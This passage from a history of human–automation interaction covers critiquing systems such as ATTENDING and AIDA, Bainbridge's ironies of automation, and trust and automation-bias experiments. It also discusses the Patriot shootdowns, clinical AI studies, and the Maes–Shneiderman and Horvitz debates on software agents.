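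Miller and his colleagues therefore turned the same medical knowledge into a set of tools called Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer. A doctor could ask which diseases resemble gout, or enter a few findings that puzzled her. For fever, a certain heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR ranked 135 possibilities, with an infection of the heart's lining first. She could also enter her own diagnosis for QMR to critique. It then listed the findings the diagnosis explained, the expected findings she hadn't seen, and the tests that would help confirm the diagnosis.

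QMR was quicker than INTERNIST-1 but still not easy to use. According to HCPLive, an American news site for doctors, entering a patient's data took a long time, and users needed up to six months to become skilled at operations such as critiquing a diagnosis. Miller (1994), in *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, acknowledged that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use. Dropping the oracle model had not been enough to win doctors over, so that model cannot have been the only obstacle. Miller and Masarie also had a reason to emphasise its faults, since they had built its replacement.

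### How a critiquing system works

A critiquing system, or critic, comments on the user's own solution without first offering one. In *Critiquing systems for decision support*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, Irandoust (2006) distinguishes critics from expert systems by their input. An expert system receives a description of the problem, while a critic also receives the user's solution. Irandoust traces this use of "critic" to a 1986 work by Perry Miller, an anaesthetist and computer scientist at Yale (not the Miller of QMR).

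Perry Miller's program ATTENDING, which he described in 1983, critiqued plans for anaesthesia. It worked roughly like this:

1. The anaesthetist entered the patient's medical problems, the operation, and her plan for putting the patient to sleep and keeping him asleep.
2. The program broke the plan down into separate choices, such as the drug for each stage and whether to put a tube into the windpipe.
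3. For each choice, it looked up the risks for a patient with those problems, and the risks of the alternatives.
4. If another choice seemed safer, it explained why. If hers was reasonable, it said so.
5. It combined these comments into a few paragraphs of English.

Suppose a patient with asthma has just eaten and needs an urgent operation. The anaesthetist plans to put him to sleep with a mask. A critiquing system could warn that food might come up from his stomach and enter his lungs, and that a tube in the windpipe would protect them. It could add that the tube might set off his asthma, and that numbing only the area being operated on would avoid both dangers, if the operation allowed it. The anaesthetist would then know about risks she may have overlooked, and would still have her own plan to change or defend.

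Anaesthesia suited this approach because several plans are often acceptable and anaesthetists have different habits. In the blinded test of MYCIN, judges had marked down one another's reasonable prescriptions. A critiquing program can accept any reasonable plan and comment only where it finds a problem. The team behind ONCOCIN, the cancer program at Stanford, developed a critiquing version for a similar reason, as doctors had found it annoying to override the program's proposal when their own treatment differed only slightly.

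A critic can work out its own solution and compare it with the user's, or it can check the user's solution for known faults. The second method requires less knowledge. A spelling checker, for example, can find mistakes in a letter that it could not have written. Irandoust therefore considers critics suitable for open-ended work, such as design, where nobody can give a program all the knowledge it would need to solve the problem. Critics may still miss mistakes that their designers did not think of, so critiquing makes brittleness less damaging but does not remove it.

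### Thirty pilots and a poor route

Designers who worried about brittleness usually kept a person in charge of the final decision. Smith, McCoy and Layton call this the typical "safety valve" in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (1997), and they had already tested whether it works.

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to decide what to do about four flights already in the air. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version.

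| Version | How the pilot got a new route |
|---|---|
| Sketching | He drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out fuel, altitude and arrival time |
| On request | He could also set limits on turbulence and rain or snow, and ask the computer for the shortest route within them |
| Automatic | He had both of these tools, but the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem |

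In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across the route from Portland to the Chicago area. One pilot with the sketching version drew two routes, one north of the storms and one south. While drawing the southern route, he decided the storms might move further south than forecast and moved the route to allow for this. He then compared the two and chose to go north.

The computer could not have made that adjustment, because it treated forecasts as certain. Layton and colleagues chose the third case so that this weakness would produce a poor suggestion. They wanted to see whether pilots who received the suggestion at the start would forget what they knew about forecasts. Smith, McCoy and colleagues state in their NASA report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one of the designs led four times as many pilots to accept a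 poor change of route. The early suggestion had drawn pilots towards that change.

With ten pilots per version, a fourfold difference could be as few as four pilots against one, so the exact ratio doesn't mean much. The direction of the difference is more convincing, because pilots with the automatic version had every tool the others had and were told they could reject the suggestion and develop their own plan. The suggestion still affected how these experienced pilots examined the problem, and a person who checks a machine's answer needs to examine the problem independently.

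The experiment does not show that pilots should always plan without suggestions. Layton and colleagues expected the sketching group to find less efficient routes when many routes were possible. In the second case, for instance, a pilot working alone could easily overlook the headwinds to the south. An airline would have to weigh the fuel its pilots would waste on ordinary days against the bad routes they would avoid on unusual ones. The researchers picked the third case because the computer would fail on it, so the case does not show how often such failures happen.

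### Critiquing in the blood bank

Philip Smith, who had worked on the flight-planning study, also took part in one of the few controlled tests of a critic. The task was to identify a patient's antibodies, which a medical technologist may need to do before a transfusion because the wrong donor blood can cause a dangerous reaction. She mixes the patient's plasma with several samples of red cells that have known surface markers, called antigens. If a sample doesn't react, she can usually rule out the antibodies that would have attacked its antigens. She continues until she can explain all the reactions. But a very weak antibody may not react, so she can rule out the right answer by following the usual method.

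AIDA, the Antibody Identification Assistant, let technologists do this on a screen and commented as they worked, whereas ATTENDING had commented only once it had a complete plan. For example, if a technologist crossed out an antibody that the results had not excluded, AIDA could point out the mistake before she based further steps on it.

*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists who used the critic with a control group who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often (p < 0.000005). Such an extreme result would be very unlikely if the critic made no difference, but the p-value does not measure the size of the difference.

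Guerlain and colleagues published a fuller evaluation in 1999, which included a case outside AIDA's competence. The critic eliminated misdiagnoses on the cases it was designed for. On the other case, technologists who had the critic still did better than those without it, although some of them got the answer wrong. They probably did better because they were doing the analysis themselves and collecting several kinds of evidence, which gave them a chance to notice what the program didn't cover. One case is too few to show that critics are always safe outside their competence.

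The control group had no help, so AIDA's success shows that a critic can be much better than nothing, but not that it is better than a program that gives its answer first. The pilots' experiment is evidence against giving an answer first, at least when the answer is bad, but none of its three versions was a critic in ATTENDING's sense. Together the two studies make a reasonable case for critiquing, but neither compares it directly with giving an answer first.

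### What critiquing costs

A critiquing system can comment only after the person has done the work. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) presents this as the basic idea, since the aim is to support the user's own decision. But many people buy software to avoid work. A hospital with too few anaesthetists saves no time by using a program that waits for each of them to write a plan, though the plans may be safer.

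A critic is also of little use to someone who cannot produce a first attempt. A village nurse with no doctor nearby might be much better off with a system that gives answers. If a program is nearly always right and its user is not, asking the user to answer first mostly produces mistakes for the program to correct. The case for critiquing is strongest when the user and the program each have useful knowledge but neither has enough, which is how Woods described most real work.

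A critiquing system that comments only on a finished plan may be too late for someone in a hurry, while one that comments on every step can be a nuisance. People who have just written a plan may defend it against good criticism, so critiquing can replace a bias towards the machine's first idea with a bias towards their own. They may also take the system's silence as approval, which is a form of automation bias.

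Critiquing weakens the double-bind but does not remove it. The anaesthetist has real authority over a plan she wrote, and there is a record of what she intended before the computer commented. But the comment may be recorded too. If she ignores a written warning and the patient dies, a lawyer will ask her why, and an anaesthetist who expects that question may start following every warning.

Gerhard Fischer, whose laboratory in Colorado built critics for designers, also warns in *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans* (2022) of "participatory overload", in which people have to help solve problems they don't care about. He groups critiquing systems with programs that adapt their behaviour to the user, and lists the user's lack of control as a weakness of such programs. The user of a critic writes the plan, but the critic's designers largely determine which problems it flags and when.

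### From critics to assistants

Guy Boy, a French engineer who worked on aircraft and spacecraft, published *Intelligent Assistant Systems* in 1991. An intelligent assistant helps a person with a task that the person still directs, and Boy took the copilot as his model. He thought beginners recognise few situations and have to reason through each one, while experienced operators recognise many and reason much less. An assistant that suits a beginner could therefore slow an expert down.

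Brézillon (2011), in *From expert systems to context-based intelligent assistant systems*, divides this history into five successive generations: expert systems, joint cognitive systems, "intelligent systems" that draw the user's attention to useful information, intelligent assistants, and assistants that take explicit account of context. By context he means the circumstances that affect how a person should apply a piece of knowledge. His own projects had taught him that context matters. He describes an expert system for a French power company that worked well but was too closely tied to local circumstances for the company to use easily elsewhere.

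Brézillon calls his account a "testimony", and it is the view of a participant who was working on the last generation himself. The earlier generations overlapped, since DEC was still expanding XCON when Woods published his criticism of expert systems. Brézillon writes that the term "joint cognitive system" stressed that neither the user nor the machine could solve the problem alone. Woods had asked instead that the pair do better than either one, which can be a sensible aim even when each could solve the problem alone.

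Brézillon is most useful on how an assistant should behave. In his design, the program follows the operator's actions, compares the process she is controlling with a simulation of it, and stays silent while the two agree. If they begin to differ, it gives her time to react before alerting her. It handles minor problems itself and prepares information for serious ones. When she overrides it, it asks her what was different about the situation so it can learn from her.

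Unlike ATTENDING, this assistant doesn't require the operator to write out a plan, because it can observe her actions. This avoids much of the extra work of critiquing, but the assistant has to infer what she is trying to do, which Suchman's photocopier could not do. The timing of the alert also matters. An early alert may interrupt an operator who is already dealing with the problem, and a late one may leave her no time to act. Brézillon gives no rule for how long the assistant should wait. A delay that suited the controller of a Paris subway line, one of the settings he worked in, could be far too long for the driver in Wiener's example, who brakes only when the car is about to hit the wall.

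## 1983 to today: What supervising automation does to skill and trust

Brézillon's assistant left the operator in control and alerted her only when the process went off course. In many chemical plants and power stations by the early 1980s, a computer controlled the process instead, and the operator watched it and took over if it failed. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied how operators control industrial processes, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people do this job badly and that automation makes them worse at it.

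### The job that automation leaves

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to eliminate them. But designers can only automate what they know how to automate, so the operator gets whatever is left. This usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge called what is left an arbitrary collection of tasks, and believed designers often gave little thought to supporting it.

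An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new level of output with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing above and below the target. Physical skills decline without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may overcorrect like a beginner when she has to take over. Her task is also harder because the plant is probably already behaving strangely by then.

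The operator's knowledge declines too. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by doing something to it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency has no time to do this.

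Bainbridge cited experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth and concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. This slightly overstates Mackworth's results. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer and reported its occasional double jumps, and their accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 15% in the first half-hour. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

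Her most serious objection was that the company had installed the computer because it controlled the plant better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check it. If the computer uses more information and makes decisions faster than the operator can, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

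An operator can sometimes recognize a bad decision without working out the best one. A pilot, for example, can see that a suggested route goes through a thunderstorm. Bainbridge's argument applies best where a bad decision looks like a good one until it is too late to correct, or where the operator has only the information the computer provides.

### Practice, alarms and automatic shutdown

Bainbridge did not conclude that companies should stop automating. Her advice depended on how quickly someone had to respond to a failure.

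| Situation | Bainbridge's advice |
|---|---|
| Shutting down is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can wait several minutes | The operator can work out what is wrong and act by hand |
| There is less time, but more than a few seconds | The operator uses responses she has practised often on a realistic simulator, and the machine does any steps she has no time for |
| The failure takes seconds and gives no warning | The response must be automatic, whatever it costs |

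Bainbridge thought that a plant should not be built if its fastest failures would have unacceptable consequences and no reliable automatic response to them was possible.

To preserve skills, Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. If managers found that laughable, she argued, they had to provide simulators for practice instead. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless management was there. Managers presumably saw this as disobedience, but it gave the operators the kind of practice she recommended.

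Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An automatic controller can hide a leak, for example, by pumping harder to compensate, until the controller reaches its limit and the operator suddenly has a large leak to deal with. She also thought that if a person had to check a computer's individual decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed the person could follow, even if another method was more efficient. Michie wanted much the same when he asked designers to stay inside the "human window", where people can follow a program's reasoning.

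Training can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted operators to learn general strategies for solving problems. She found it ironic that companies trained people to follow instructions and then relied on them for intelligence when the instructions didn't cover a situation.

She ended this part of the paper by suggesting that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Operators get plenty of practice in their normal work if a plant has alarms every day, but almost none if it fails once in five years, unless somebody pays for it. But companies often automate to spend less on operators, and while the plant runs well, nothing shows that the operators have lost their skills.

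Bainbridge argued from other people's studies and did not measure how fast an operator's skills decline. Some of that evidence was more favourable to automation than the title of her paper suggests. In one set of studies, people controlled a simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator.

### How trust became measurable

Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a computer if designers made it fail more often in order to keep them alert. In the late 1980s, Bonnie Muir at the University of Toronto began measuring that trust. She had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and rate how much they trusted a pump that they could leave on automatic or control by hand.

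Muir and her supervisor, Neville Moray, found that people used the automatic pump when they trusted it and took over when they did not. Any sign of incompetence in the pump reduced their trust, even when it didn't affect the plant's output. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other functions, but not to separate equipment. The more people trusted the pump, the less they checked it, so someone who trusted it too much would be slow to discover the mistake.

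John Lee and Moray used a similar simulated plant in the early 1990s. Trust fell when a pump developed a fault, then gradually recovered. Lee and Moray could model a person's current trust from her earlier trust, the plant's recent performance and any recent faults. People tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own ability, and manual control when they had more confidence in themselves. A person who has lost confidence through lack of practice may therefore keep using automatic control that she knows performs poorly.

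Operators can rely on automation too much (misuse) or too little (disuse). In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, and blamed designers who ignored how rare the danger was. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a detector catches 99% of real faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of checks where there is no fault. If one check in 10,000 involves a real fault, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. An operator who starts to ignore this detector is right that most of its alarms are false, but she will probably ignore the real alarm too.

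Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review from 2004, defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Besides calibration, the match between trust and what the machine can do, Lee and See described two other properties of trust:

- Resolution is how finely trust follows changes in capability. If a program's detection rate falls from 90% to 50% and a radiologist trusts it only slightly less, her trust has poor resolution.
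- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A radiologist might trust the same program on fractures but not on tumours, or stop trusting it on the day the scanner is faulty.

Lee and See held that people base trust on how well a machine has performed, on how it works, and on what its designers meant it to do. Performance is the easiest of these to observe, but people learn little about rare failures from their own experience. If a program makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 cases on average, a user who has seen 500 cases has about a 61% chance of having seen none. If she has seen none, she can't tell the program from a perfect one by experience, so she needs to know its test results and the conditions in which it fails.

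People's general attitudes towards automation are a poor guide to how well they monitor it. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

### A hundred events and an unreliable aid

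A person can also rely on a machine more than her opinion of it justifies. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives full scores for what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight short flights, they had to respond to events such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers had told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

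| What the aid did | Number of events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no announcement | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. Students with the aid also made what she calls commission errors, following 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design.

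Overall, though, the students with the aid scored better. They gained about 11 correct responses when it was right and lost about 6 when it failed. Whether the aid was worth having depends on how serious the errors were. If a mistake on the 12 events where the aid failed were about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on the other 88, the gain and the loss would cancel out. In a real cockpit the ratio could easily be higher, since an aid is likely to fail in unusual conditions.

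On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. By Lee and See's standard they trusted it too little, yet they still relied on it when they should not have. Those who made more errors of either kind tended to agree that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility". This correlation can't show whether the attitude caused the errors or the students explained their errors that way afterwards.

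In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested some obvious remedies. Adding a second crew member to help watch the instruments made no difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction or training people that they must verify it. Explaining automation bias to participants beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce. A warning can make people more suspicious of the aid's instructions, but in these cases the aid gave them no instruction to question.

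These were students with little practice, so professionals might do better. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also tested airline pilots accustomed to automated cockpits. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, though this may only be because careful pilots also feel accountable. Some pilots later remembered seeing cues that had not been there, so a pilot who tells an investigator why he followed the computer may be wrong without lying.

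Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn against explaining every missed event as complacency. How people use an alerting tool depends on the case, their skills and the tool's design. A busy person may reasonably check first where the computer has flagged something. This strategy still leads to misses, but telling the person to be less complacent doesn't address the lack of time behind it.

### More automation, harder falls

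In 2014 researchers combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked each experiment's conditions by how much the machine did, then by how well people performed, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The resulting score could range from −1, if more automation always went with worse performance, to 1, if it always went with better.

The average was 0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for taking over by hand after the automation had broken down. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall further. People also tended to know less about what was going on as automation increased, though the results differed between experiments.

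The effect seemed much larger when automation crossed the line in the four-function model between analysing information and choosing what to do. In experiments that crossed this line, the averages were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for taking over. A program that reads X-rays crosses it when it drafts the report's conclusion rather than only marking a suspected fracture. The researchers recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over by hand is a serious concern.

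The numbers have several weaknesses. They are based on rankings, so they measure how consistently performance changed but not by how much. Only nine of the experiments measured how well people took over by hand, the researchers looked for the dividing line after seeing the main results, and most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so their doubts about predicting performance in complex systems apply here too.

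A simulated flying experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) is consistent with this. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and they controlled weapon release than when everything was automated.

### Patriot, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer tracks objects on radar, classifies them and can fire missiles automatically. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, states that Patriot successfully engaged Iraqi ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while operating fully automatically and monitored by operators. It also reports an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly aircraft, which it attributes to misclassified radar tracks.

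On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules for recognising such missiles covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew also lacked communications equipment that would have shown them more of the surrounding airspace.

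They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The board found that they were fully trained, but mainly to recognise threats rather than to identify false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy fighter. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its operators were trained to trust the software. Such procedures suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the computer mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, crews would see about ten false alarms and nine real attacks. Not every flight passed a Patriot radar, but the example shows that most alarms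 can be false even when the error rate is low.

The term "automation bias" doesn't fit the Tornado shootdown well, although *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes Army air-defence incidents among its case studies. The Patriot crew had very little evidence that the computer was wrong. Air Marshal Slemon had a few minutes in 1960 and knew that Khrushchev was in New York. The Patriot crew had less time and knew less, so an order to be more sceptical might not have saved the Tornado. Better classification rules, working communications and practice with false alarms would have had a better chance.

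Removing the crew would not have helped either, since the same computer would have fired at the same aircraft. People also could not have handled every ballistic missile by hand. The case supports an automatic response to ballistic missiles and more human involvement when a target could be an aircraft.

### Recent evidence from medicine

Bainbridge's worry about skill now extends to doctors. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it in the three months afterwards.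 Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was observational, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers' adjustments did not cover. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the later period, counting those with AI, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. With AI they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it in the earlier period. Randomised trials have generally found that such AI increases detection, so something besides lost skill had probably changed.

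Three months is also very quick for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the computer's mark, a habit they could perhaps drop in a few weeks. To find out, researchers would need to assign doctors at random to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it, and again later.

The evidence on wrong advice is better, because experimenters can decide in advance who receives it. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Experience gave only partial protection against wrong suggestions. The most experienced group gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong, while the least experienced group fell from about 80% to 20%.

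In a 2025 preprint, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group got advice without errors, and the other got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnosis and the second 73.3%. The trial had no group without advice, so it doesn't show how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone. Part of the difference may be the loss of good advice on those three cases. Because the cases were written, there was also no patient present who could contradict the advice.

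*Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 participants, tested the same problem in office work. Participants checked values that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports, accepting each one or flagging it as wrong. Those who also had to correct the values they flagged accepted more wrong values. Employers should therefore expect staff to challenge an AI's output less often when doing so means extra work.

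The benefits can still outweigh these errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for knee ligament tears on scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, although researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. Like the students with the flight aid, the clinicians made new kinds of error but far fewer errors overall. These figures don't show whether clinicians using AI are more accurate than the AI alone.

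### Keep people practised, or remove the need for them

One reading of this evidence is that designers should keep people active. Someone who may have to take over should do some of the work herself, make real decisions and practise handling failures, even if routine performance suffers a little.

The other reading is that designers should automate fully, because supervised automation combines a machine that still needs help with a person who is no longer ready to give it. Hawley and colleagues trace one version of this view to the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis, who advised designers in 1970 to "let the machine do it" whenever it could. People usually justified this by saying that machines are cheaper to make reliable than people, and that many systems perform better with fewer human tasks. Hawley and colleagues object, as Bainbridge did, that this leaves the operator with whatever was too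 hard or expensive to automate. That is a good objection when the system still needs an operator, but it doesn't apply if the system can handle its own failures.

Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, chose full automation for this reason. Around 2013 it let employees use cars that drove themselves on motorways but needed a person ready to take over. Cameras showed people using their phones, putting on make-up and sleeping. The company gave up that design and worked on cars that need no driver. In 2025 its researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than a benchmark for human drivers over 56.7 million miles. This is the company's own analysis, and it covers only the places where Waymo operates. The evidence on partly automated cars is less clear than Google's experience suggests. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*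 (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more, while others found their mental workload was much the same as in ordinary driving.

Full automation makes most sense when the machine can stop safely, as a car often can by pulling over but an aircraft in flight cannot, when failures happen too fast for anyone to help, and when tests without a supervisor show that the machine performs well enough in the conditions it will meet. Keeping people active makes more sense when they have minutes to act and information the machine lacks, and when their employer will pay for regular practice. If neither set of conditions holds, a supervisor may do little except take the blame for failures.

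A company that wants its program to work without human supervision usually has to run it under supervision first to find out whether it can. Oxipit recommended this for ChestLink, its program that reports healthy chest X-rays. But if radiologists have become used to approving the program's reports, their approval is weak evidence that the reports are right. A hospital could instead have radiologists read a random sample of films without seeing the program's answers. To be 95% confident that the program wrongly calls fewer than one in 1,000 films healthy, the hospital would need about 3,000 such readings without finding an error. This is a lot of work for a department short of radiologists, but it would also give them practice.

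## 1994–2013: Software assistants for everyone

Radiologists and plant operators have years of training, and their employers can pay for more. In the 1990s, computers and the World Wide Web reached millions of people with no training, and researchers disagreed about how to help them. Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Laboratory wanted to give people software agents that would learn their habits and act for them, while Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland favored better tools that left people in control.

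### Maes and Shneiderman

In 1982 Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" for programs that let people point at what they want on a screen, see the result at once and undo it if it is wrong. Dragging a file into a folder is an example. In a 1994 article quoted in Elon University's collection of predictions, Maes objected that the user then has to start every task and monitor every event. She proposed "indirect management" instead, which she described as a "cooperative process" in which the person and the computer can both take the initiative (quoted in *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes).

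Shneiderman and Maes debated the matter before two conference audiences (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997). Shneiderman's best evidence was a chart his team had made for a juvenile justice department. It plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how many days staff had taken to decide on their treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and the chart clearly showed that many decisions had taken much longer. It also contained odd lines, which the team first took for a bug. These were young people arrested in drug raids, who had all come in on the same day and received treatment plans at the same time. Nobody had thought to look for such a group, so nobody could have told an agent to find it. A program could search for clusters of every kind, but it would probably find many that don't matter, and someone would still have to go through them.

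Maes's best argument was that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would still rather have someone else fix it. A better interface doesn't help a person who doesn't want to do the task. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, let people hand over the sale of a second-hand CD to a software agent. The owner could tell the agent to ask for $12, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months, and the agent did all the haggling. Although Maes described her approach as cooperative, Kasbah fully automated a small task.

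She admitted that people who delegate a task don't learn how to do it. She thought this was fine as long as she could always call a mechanic. But Bainbridge's plant operators were the people the company called when the automation failed.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title of the debate suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, and that users must be able to understand and bypass them. Shneiderman accepted that software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine adjusts its fuel mixture while the driver presses the pedal, provided that the user could still predict what would happen. Both thought the most successful programs so far had not used cartoon characters, and both expected speech to be useful mainly when people's hands were busy.

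Maes and Shneiderman were also thinking of different users. Maes pointed out that Shneiderman mostly worked with professionals who had well-organised data, while she worked with amateurs on the Web. She thought it would be very hard to build an agent that was always right, so she chose tasks in which a mistake would do little harm. If an agent suggests a dull web page, for example, the user can ignore it.

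Shneiderman and Maes disagreed more seriously about responsibility. Shneiderman thought calling software "intelligent" and "autonomous" encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. Maes replied that people should take responsibility for their agents, and that she didn't see why agents raised a special problem.

An accident with a camera suggests that her answer was too simple. During one of the debates, Alan Wexelblat took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera. Most came out blurred because he didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for using it, and perhaps the manufacturer for not showing what was in focus. If three parties can be at fault for a blurred photograph, it seems unfair to hold users alone responsible for agents that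 have learned their behaviour and act while the users are away.

Shneiderman ended by pleading for studies of real users doing real tasks, but neither of them presented an experiment that compared the two approaches.

### When should an assistant act unasked?

Two years later, Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* offered a way to combine them. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had built a program called LookOut that worked with the company's email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to arrange a meeting. It could then open her calendar and fill in an appointment for her to correct. If it couldn't work out the day, it showed her the right week and left the rest to her.

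Horvitz's rule for when to do this comes from decision theory. Let p be the probability that the user wants the help. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, acting gains her b if she wants the help and costs her c if she doesn't. The expected gain from acting is

pb − (1 − p)c

This is positive only if p is greater than c/(b + c). With b = 2 and c = 3, the threshold is 3/5, so the assistant should act only if it is more than 60% likely that she wants it to. If she is concentrating on something else, an interruption would do more harm, and with b = 2 and c = 8 the threshold rises to 80%. If she is in a hurry, the help is worth more to her, and with b = 7 and c = 3 the threshold falls to 30%.

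An assistant can also ask first. A question is less useful than getting the job done straight away, but an unwanted question does less harm than an unwanted action. Here are some invented values for all three choices:

| | She wants the help | She doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 | −3 |
| Ask | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Asking is better than doing nothing if p is above 0.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 25%. Acting is better than asking only if p is above 2.5/(0.5 + 2.5), or about 83%. So the assistant should do nothing below 25%, ask between 25% and 83%, and act above that. At 70% it would have acted under the simpler rule, but now it should ask. If the question were so irritating that asking gained only 1 when she wanted help and lost 2 when she didn't, the assistant should never ask.

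Timing matters too. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before opening the calendar, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore waited before offering help, and withdrew if the user ignored it. Microsoft's Clippy, an animated paperclip that volunteered tips to people using Office, is an example of unwanted help that bothered users more than its designers expected. According to a 2013 HuffPost history of Siri, TIME magazine included Clippy in its list of the 50 worst inventions.

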